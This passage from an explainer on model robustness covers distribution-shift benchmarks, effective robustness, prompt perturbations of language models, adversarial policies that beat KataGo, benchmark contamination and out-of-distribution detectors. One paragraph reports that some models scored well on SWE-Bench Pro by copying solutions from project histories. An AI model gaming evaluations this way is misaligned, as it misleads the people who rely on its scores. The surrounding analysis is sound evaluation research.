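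Every classifier did worse on the new pictures. The accuracy gap is the simplest measure of this:

$$G = acc_1 - acc_2$$

Here $acc_1$ is accuracy on the original test and $acc_2$ is accuracy on the new one. The gap was 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues split the gap into three parts. If $L$ is the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the distributions they came from, then

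$$G = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{tuning}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Sampling means luck in which pictures ended up in the new set. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, it should change a score by only about one point either way. Tuning means that developers had adjusted their models to suit the old test pictures. If it were the main cause, later models should have lost more, since developers had tuned them against the same pictures for longer. Instead, the more accurate models lost slightly less. Their scores on ImageNet followed the line $acc_2 = 1.11 \times acc_1 - 20.2\%$ closely:

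| Model | Original test | New test | Predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |

The remaining explanation is that the distribution of pictures changed. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures are slightly harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate pictures. However, the new pictures don't seem to be harder for people. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on both ImageNet sets. So the classifiers were brittle even when researchers tried hard to match the original set.

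### Shifts that occur in practice

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that developers meet in real use, such as coming from new hospitals, cameras or users. In one dataset, a model that looks for tumours in images of tissue was right 93.2% of the time on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 70.3% of the time on images from another hospital.

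A model can also score lower in a new place because the cases there are harder. In a task that involves finding wheat heads in photographs, the heads are harder to separate in regions where wheat is grown more densely. Koh and colleagues therefore kept the test pictures the same and changed the training data. A model trained on other regions scored 49.6%, while one whose training data included some pictures from the test regions scored 63.3%. Harder test pictures can't explain the 13.7-point gap, since both models saw the same ones. However, this comparison requires enough labelled examples from the new place to train on.

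Average accuracy can also hide a failure on a small group. If a model gets 95% of 950 common cases right and 40% of 50 rare ones, its average is still 92%. Worst-group accuracy reports the lowest score of any group $g$:

$$acc_{worst} = \min_g acc_g$$

In a WILDS task on detecting toxic comments, accuracy averaged 92.2% but was only 56.0% for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy. A training method that focuses on the worst-scoring group raised that figure to 70.0%, so at least 14 points of the gap were avoidable, even if that group's comments were harder to classify.

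Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when groups are small. If a model had a true accuracy of 90% on each of 16 groups, and the test had 50 items per group, the lowest score would typically be about 82% by chance alone.

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops and left out several real shifts that had little effect. The benchmark shows that natural shifts can seriously hurt performance, but we can't use it to estimate how often they do.

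### Accuracy beyond the trend

Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% after a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The first has the smaller gap, but the second is still slightly more accurate. Taori and colleagues propose comparing each model with ordinary models that have the same original accuracy. They call the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy that the trend predicts on the shifted test. On the ImageNet line above, a model with an original accuracy of 80% should get $1.11 \times 80 - 20.2 = 68.6\%$ on the new pictures. If it gets 71.6%, its effective robustness is 3 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a stretched scale, so their values would differ slightly.)

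"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models for effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on the standard test predicts. Most methods for making models robust gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, even when they helped with artificial noise or blur. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even then, some of the best results among highly accurate models were only one or two percentage points above the predicted accuracy.

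A method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate. On a test that used the worst of several similar video frames, models trained on pictures deliberately altered to fool them averaged 6.7 points above the trend. But their accuracy on the original test had fallen so much that the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, $\tau = acc_2(f') - acc_2(f)$, where $f'$ is the model with the new method and $f$ is the same model without it.

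Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 models and found similar trends for satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data. They converted each accuracy with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, much like the logit. After this conversion, a straight line relating accuracy on the two ImageNet tests explained 99.6% of the variation across 219 models.

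A simplified model suggests why such a line could appear. Imagine that each of two categories is a bell-shaped cloud of points, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A classifier separates them using a direction $\theta$ of length one, so its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta \cdot \mu / \sigma)$. Now suppose a shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, moves it a distance $\beta_0$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. The new accuracy satisfies

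$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(acc_1) + \frac{\beta_0}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta \cdot \Delta$$

In a space with many dimensions, a randomly chosen $\Delta$ is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier falls near the same line. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, for example, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to 82%, and one with 99% drops to 95%. But if someone who knows the classifier chooses $\Delta$ to cause mistakes, the last term can be large and the trend no longer applies.

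### When the trend breaks

On the tissue images, Miller and colleagues found no precise trend. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on the new hospital. Random noise in CIFAR-10 pictures also gave a weak trend. Its $R^2$ was 0.44, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures. Training on other data first can also move a model off the line, though it often doesn't.

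A model that scores higher on ordinary data can even score lower on shifted data. In the earlier cow and camel example, the background rule scored higher than the outline rule on ordinary pictures but much lower on new ones. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports reversals like this in real data. When this happens, a developer who picks the model with the best score on ordinary data will miss the models that perform best on shifted data.

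Wrong labels can cause a reversal too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour usually matched their label. When some training labels were wrong and the models memorised them, models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the shift. The usual trend returned when the labels were clean or training stopped early. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relationship between accuracy before and after a shift when the data contain misleading correlations.

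Shortcuts are a common reason to worry about a shift, and they also undermine attempts to predict accuracy on the shifted data without labels. One prediction method measures how often pairs of models agree on the new data, since agreement often follows the same line as accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the groups in the data involve strong misleading correlations.

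Effective robustness is also hard to apply to leading language models. Calculating $\beta$ requires many ordinary models trained on comparable data, and companies rarely disclose what data they used.

### Sorting items by difficulty

A model's score can fall on a new test because a larger share of the items are hard, even if the model handles each kind of item as well as before. Suppose it gets 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. On a test with 80% easy items it scores 88%, and on one with half easy and half hard items it scores 77.5%. If researchers report separate scores for easy and hard items, they can see that neither has changed.

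*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) similarly gives each picture a "confusion score", calculated from a model's own probabilities. Shifted test sets contained more pictures with high scores, and this was a major source of the drop in accuracy. But a picture that confuses a model may be easy for a person, so this result doesn't rule out brittleness. To rule it out, researchers have to measure how hard the pictures are for people.

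When test items are chosen because a model fails on them, the first scores exaggerate how bad models are in general, and later scores can exaggerate progress. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than this ResNet-50 did little better than chance on them, while more accurate models improved sharply.

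### Matched variants and consistency

With language models, researchers can often change one part of a test item and keep the rest. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed prompts without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or rephrasing. These changes accounted for up to half of the variation in a model's performance, and a single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. The ranking result is hard to interpret alone, because two models with nearly equal scores may swap places if researchers rerun the test unchanged.

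In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) found that replacing words with synonyms lowered scores significantly for nearly all models and tasks. Changes to sentence structure had mixed effects and occasionally raised scores. Larger models were not consistently more robust. The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence. That is plausible, but synonyms are rarely exact, and a less common word can make a question harder for people too.

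Results from different studies are also hard to compare, because researchers write their own software to make the changes. "Add typos" might mean one wrong letter per sentence or one per word. *perturber* (2026) addresses this with 68 standard changes and a check on how well each one preserves meaning. The check caught two faults in *perturber*'s software.

A drop in average accuracy can miss some of the instability. If a model loses 15 items and gains 15 others, its score stays the same. Consistency measures how often the result stays the same across all $k$ versions of an item:

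$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r_{i1} = r_{i2} = \dots = r_{ik}]$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the model's answer to version $j$ of item $i$, or whether that answer was correct if the versions have different correct answers. A model that is always wrong in the same way gets a perfect score, so consistency is only useful alongside accuracy. Consistency also depends on chance, since many models give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so researchers should first measure how consistent a model is when the prompt stays the same.

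### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose a model answers 200 items in their original form and as variants. It solves 180 originals and 150 variants:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 144 | 36 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 14 |

The accuracy gap is 90% − 75% = 15 points. The result stayed the same on 144 + 14 = 158 items, so consistency is 79%.

To see whether the gap could be due to chance, we need only the 42 items whose result changed. If the variants were no harder for the model, an item would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so we would expect about 21 of each. McNemar's test compares the actual numbers, $b$ lost and $c$ gained:

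$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(36-6)^2}{42} = 21.4$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and one as high as 21.4 only a few times in a million, so the model almost certainly does worse on the variants. The same table gives a 95% range of roughly 9 to 21 points for the size of the gap, which McNemar's test doesn't measure.

The variants may still be harder for everyone. Suppose people score 85% on the same originals and 80% on the variants. We can subtract their drop from the model's:

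$$(90 - 75) - (85 - 80) = 10 \text{ points}$$

These 10 points are the best estimate of the model's extra brittleness. The estimate is less certain than the model's own drop because the human scores also vary by chance. If the human drop has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% range for the difference is about 3 to 17 points.

Comparing drops in percentage points works best when people and the model start from similar scores. If people fall from 98% to 93% and a model falls from 60% to 50%, the model loses more points, but people's error rate more than triples while the model's rises by a quarter. People also have the larger drop on the logit scale. A report should give all four scores so that readers can see when the conclusion depends on the scale.

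### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak opponent

Unlike the tests so far, a worst-case search looks for inputs that make a particular model fail. In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid and can capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for ways to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

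Researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to its weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all, and a simple rule about when to pass prevented it.

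The next adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

KataGo's strength depends on how many "visits" it makes while searching possible continuations before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. More searching helped, but even an enormous amount did not solve the problem:

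| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Even amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one particular weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win.

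If $w(o)$ is KataGo's win rate against opponent $o$, and $P$ is the distribution of opponents it normally meets, its average and worst-case skill are

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}[w(o)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_o w(o)$$

Against human players who don't know the trick, the average should be close to 100%. The worst case at 4,096 visits is at most about 3%, and it could be lower because a search finds only some of the weaknesses. For the same reason, an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a system has no weaknesses.

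### Three attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the strongest new networks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence along with two others. One trained KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

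| Defence | New adversary's method | Visits by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Practice on ring positions | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
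| Vision transformer | A ring around several small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences usually increased the computation needed to beat the programs, and the attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But newly trained adversaries still overcame every defence. The programs learned to resist the rings they had practised against but not rings in general, even though people find the different versions about equally easy to defend against.

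Training KataGo to resist a fixed attack took fairly little computation. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. The networks they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may be harder to beat.

The Go results are strong evidence that high average skill doesn't guarantee good worst-case skill, because these programs are far better than people and train by competing, which should favour robustness. The results are weaker evidence that people have no similar blind spots, because nobody has trained an adversary over a huge number of games against a person who couldn't learn from losing. People do handle the ring positions correctly, though, so the comparison is fair on those positions.

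### Leaked answers and broken items

If a model has seen the original test items during training, a lower score on the variants may reflect memory instead of brittleness. Suppose the model can solve 70% of items without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the originals. It will score $70 + 0.2 \times 30 = 76\%$ on the originals and 70% on new variants of equal difficulty. The 6-point gap comes entirely from memorised answers raising the original score.

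Broken items usually make a gap look smaller. If 30% of the items are broken and nobody can pass them in either form, a 20-point gap on the sound items becomes a 14-point gap overall.

Two popular programming benchmarks had such problems in 2026. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects, and automatic tests check each solution. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had also audited 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve. According to the blog Useful Machines, 59.4% of them had serious faults, such as tests that rejected working solutions.

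We can't apply this percentage to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with. But it amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. If none of those were solvable as written, an honest solver could score at most 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tasks may partly explain the slow progress. A score far above 84% could be a sign of memorisation.

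The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar faults. It has 731 public tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken, and OpenAI stopped recommending the test. Some tasks were too strict, vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The article also reports that the organisation Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

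### Prompts, output limits and human conditions

A model's accuracy may depend on small choices in the test's setup, such as capitalization, spacing or the order of multiple-choice options. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers have recently recommended reporting a range across several prompts, because a single score may reflect only the best prompt. If scores on the original items vary by 8 points across prompts, a 5-point drop on one set of variants means little.

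Variants can also need longer answers. A model that runs out of tokens is marked wrong even if its reasoning was correct up to that point, as on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Researchers should count these unfinished answers separately and repeat the test with a higher token limit where they can.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes what a system does in a test from what it is capable of. A person or a machine may do badly because of a limit unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, classifiers sometimes confidently label a meaningless-looking pattern "armadillo". People wouldn't normally describe the image that way, but a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. People did better than chance when Zhou and Firestone asked them to guess which label a classifier had chosen.

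Fair test conditions can differ between people and AI systems. A person needs to see an ARC grid in colour, while a language model may do better with digits. It is more important that neither side has an irrelevant handicap, such as a time limit too short for people to read the question or, as in the Standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, the loss of a model's reasoning between moves.

### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge a claim that a model is brittle:

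- **The model and its set-up:** the exact version, test date, prompts, harness, tools, amount of reasoning, number of attempts and output limit.
- **The people:** how many took part, how the researchers recruited and excluded them, and what practice, time, payment and tools they had.
- **The change:** what differs between the two versions of each item, and the evidence that the variant has the same meaning and is no harder for people.
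- **The scores:** results for people and models on both versions, with the numbers of items lost and gained, the uncertainty, and the size of any groups.
- **Ordinary variation:** how much the scores change between equivalent prompts, and when the same prompt runs again.
- **The items:** how the researchers selected them, how many are faulty, and whether the questions or answers were public before the model's training ended.
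- **The search, for a worst-case test:** how much computation the attacker used, what access it had to the model, and whether the model could learn from its losses.

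## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during use

A system that can't handle every unfamiliar input may still be safe to use if it can detect such inputs and pass them to a person. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar an input is. A hospital could attach one to a classifier for chest X-rays, so that a radiologist reads any image with a high score and the classifier handles the rest.

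### Thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of detectors for image classifiers, write the decision as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (unfamiliar)} & \text{if } S(x) \geq \lambda \\ 0 \text{ (familiar)} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the threshold. A false alarm is a familiar input that the detector flags, and a miss is an unfamiliar input that it lets through. Suppose four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four unfamiliar ones score 4, 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 4 gives one false alarm and no misses, while a threshold of 7 gives no false alarms and two misses.

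AUROC measures how well a score separates the two groups, without the need to choose a threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. In the example, the unfamiliar input scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%.

The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) describes a detector at a single threshold, and its meaning depends on which group a paper counts as "positive". Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Many other papers count familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The figures below use this second definition.

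Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, though this strongly affects how many of the flagged inputs are false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 X-rays are unfamiliar, and that the detector flags 5% of the familiar ones and misses a third of the unfamiliar ones. It sends 495 familiar and 67 unfamiliar X-rays to the radiologist, so only 12% of the flagged images are unfamiliar. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a wrong diagnosis is compared with an extra check. If it is 100 times as bad, any image with more than a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis is worth checking. But most detector scores are not probabilities, and developers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up later, so they often just choose the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

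### Confidence and energy

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, take the highest probability that the softmax function gives to any category, which they call the maximum softmax probability. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input:

$$S(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$$

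A classifier trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence was usually even higher on real digits, so it still separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. The method worked less well when the new inputs resembled the training data. For a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 80% on tweets and 61% on blogs.

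Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use logits, the raw scores that go into the softmax function. If $f_k(x)$ is the logit for category $k$, the energy is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

and a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. (The full formula has a temperature setting, which is 1 here.) Compare two inputs to a classifier with three categories:

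| Logits | Top probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 4.07 | −4.07 |
| 14, 11, 10 | 0.936 | 14.07 | −14.07 |

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are the same in both rows, so it can't separate these inputs. Their energies do differ, and indicate that the first input is less familiar. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 test image (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

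Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs have larger logits because training pushes the energy down on the training examples. However, the usual training loss also depends only on the gaps between logits, so it would be the same for both rows of the table. The loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee lower energy for familiar inputs, and the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. For the CIFAR-10 classifier and six collections of foreign images, using energy instead of confidence lowered the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC only rose from 90.9% to 91.9%, so the gain depended a lot on the choice of threshold.

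Energy can also fail far from the data. In a ReLU network, the leading logit can keep growing linearly as the input moves farther away. When it does, the input looks increasingly familiar by both confidence and energy.

### Distance and disagreement

A classifier's last hidden layer describes each input with a list of numbers, or features, $h(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far these features are from the nearest category:

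$$S(x) = \min_c \,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the features for category $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how features normally vary within a category. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in features that normally vary a lot. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another by 10, and they vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second.

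A developer can also train several models on the same data and see whether they disagree about a new input. If $H$ is entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and largest when all answers are equally likely, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average within models}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of model $m$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average of all the predictions. If two models both give "cat" and "dog" 50% each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. This might happen with a blurred photograph of a perfectly ordinary pet. If one model is certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog", the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement. That is a better sign that the training data didn't settle the answer.

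### Results depend on the chosen outliers

Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.14% for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. That version combined distances from several layers of the network and slightly altered each image before scoring it. Distance in the final features alone gave 93.92%. Zhang and colleagues later found that the Mahalanobis method did much worse than simple confidence on ImageNet, where they used a different set-up. These are AUROCs for five of the roughly 40 methods they compared:

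| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH (simplifies the features first) | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

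ASH was the worst of the five on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. "Near" outliers are harder to detect than "far" ones, but on ImageNet this is true by definition, because the researchers classed the outlier collections as near or far by how well detectors did on them. On CIFAR-10 they classed them by content. The near outliers show objects, as CIFAR-10 does, and the far ones show things like digits and textures.

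Detectors often improve a great deal when trained on outliers. When Liu and colleagues trained their classifier to give high energy to a large collection of other web images, the average FPR@95 fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. But *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the original training data from those outliers, so the method should work best when later outliers resemble them. *RankOOD* (2025), which compares 34 methods, fits this. A method that trains on outliers was the best at detecting near outliers, but the paper's own method, which uses none, beat all the outlier-trained methods on far outliers for two of its datasets.

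In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra category for everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, since they resemble cups. It couldn't do this reliably with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

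Training on outliers can also make a classifier less accurate. In another of their experiments, it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of the usual categories, such as corrupted pictures, because the classifier had learned to assign low confidence to anything unusual. A developer has to decide whether the classifier should flag a blurry picture of a dog as unfamiliar or label it "dog".

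### Does a classifier know what it hasn't seen?

Li and colleagues argue that a better formula alone would not fix these detectors, because they don't directly measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Confidence measures how unsure the classifier is about which label to give, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are.

Detectors that rely on confidence or similar scores can mistake familiar images for foreign ones, because a familiar image may still have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. These detectors could barely separate such photographs from foreign images, with an AUROC of about 60%, where 50% is chance. Models can also label foreign images confidently. Across 14 ImageNet models and several outlier collections, the scores had an average false positive rate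 of over 60% at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95).

A classifier's features can fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs because it learns only what helps separate its own categories. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing. A large network trained on varied data learns more useful features, but the detector then has to rely on the right ones. Keeping only the features that best revealed one collection of outliers made the detector worse at finding others.

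They also object to using disagreement among models to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data, the models should all converge on the same answers, so they would stop disagreeing even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a small experiment, detection got worse as the training data grew. The experiment only modelled uncertainty in the network's last layer, so it doesn't show how quickly complete networks with different starting weights would stop disagreeing.

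The argument shows that no such score is guaranteed to work, but a score can still be useful, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though it detects smoke rather than fire. A score's usefulness depends on how often it is wrong, and the ImageNet results suggest that for image classifiers it is wrong quite often.

One response is to combine several signals, since one might catch an input that another misses. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines a form of energy with how close the classifier is to changing its answer and whether the answer stays the same when the picture is flipped or cropped. On images altered to make the classifier fail, several strong detectors did little better than chance on at least one of four networks, though not all on the same one. The combination had the best average AUROC on all four. However, the attacks targeted only the classifier, so someone who knew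 about the detector might find alterations that fool both. Li and colleagues found that simpler combinations of confidence and distance helped with some models and outliers but not others.

### Generative models that prefer foreign images

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so it might seem a better choice than a classifier. A developer could train one on familiar images and flag any new image that it gives a low probability.

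Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles, and measured how many bits it needed to encode each of an image's 3,072 numbers. Fewer bits mean that the model assigns the image a higher probability. Glow needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The difference is about 3,300 bits per image, so the model assigned a typical house number a probability about $10^{994}$ times higher than that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probabilities to CIFAR-10 images.

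A model can assign a higher likelihood to an unfamiliar image than to familiar ones. Suppose images are made by choosing every pixel at random from a bell curve centred on grey. The single most likely image is plain grey, but a random draw will practically never produce it, because there are so many possible speckled images. A model that had learned this distribution perfectly would still assign plain grey a higher likelihood than any of its training images. Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model suggests a similar effect, in which the difference in likelihood between two collections of images depends partly on how much the pixels vary in each.

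Li and colleagues add that a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a spread of 1. The correct model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. A model wrongly centred far to the left flags the largest numbers, and its AUROC is 92.1%. The wrong model does better here because the unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger than the familiar ones. We can't say which detector is best without knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

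### Inputs that look familiar but need a new rule

The scores described so far depend only on the input and the model's response to it, so they can't reveal a pure concept shift, such as swapped "cat" and "dog" labels. Adding 27 + 62 in base 9 is a milder case. The digits are ordinary, and only a few words elsewhere in the question indicate that the usual method will give the wrong answer. A detector that measures how common the text is might not flag the question.

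The opposite can happen too, when an input is far from the training data but a known rule already settles the answer. Rocha and colleagues built an experiment around this. Their training data were 1,200 points from the function

$$f(x,y) = \sin(x^2 + y^2)$$

at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre. The test queries were at distances of 2.2 to 4. Since a sine wave repeats every $2\pi$, or about 6.28, some distant queries have the same answer as points inside the training range:

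| Distance from centre | $x^2 + y^2$ | After subtracting 6.28 | Within the training range of 1 to 4.84? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | −0.03 | No |
| 3 | 9 | 2.72 | Yes |

The query at distance 3 is further from the data than the one at 2.5, but someone who knows that the pattern repeats can use the data to answer it. They could answer 56.3% of the distant queries this way.

An ensemble of six neural networks was badly wrong on all the distant queries. Its error was 4.43 on queries whose answers the rule determined and 4.21 on the others, although the true values always lie between −1 and 1. The ensemble was also overconfident, because its networks' predictions differed from each other by only about a quarter of their error. In a related test, the predictions of ordinary ReLU networks were also wrong but differed even less, because they all continued in straight lines in much the same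 direction.

Distance and disagreement both ranked the queries in the wrong order. Queries whose answers the rule determined were further from the training data on average (1.16 against 0.82), and the networks disagreed about them more (0.78 against 0.57). A program that searched through formulas found the exact rule and answered these queries with almost no error. When the researchers removed sine from its available operations, the program returned a wrong formula, but the formula's poor fit to the training data showed that it was wrong.

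Rocha and colleagues conclude that a system can reliably identify its correct answers only if it uses an exact rule, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The networks did very badly on both kinds of query, so a detector that made them abstain on every query would have been right. The scores were "backwards" only when judged by which queries a system with the right rule could have answered. That system also had considerable help from having sine among its operations. The training data covered just 0.61 of a full wave, so they couldn't by themselves establish that the pattern repeats.

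### Uncertainty in language models

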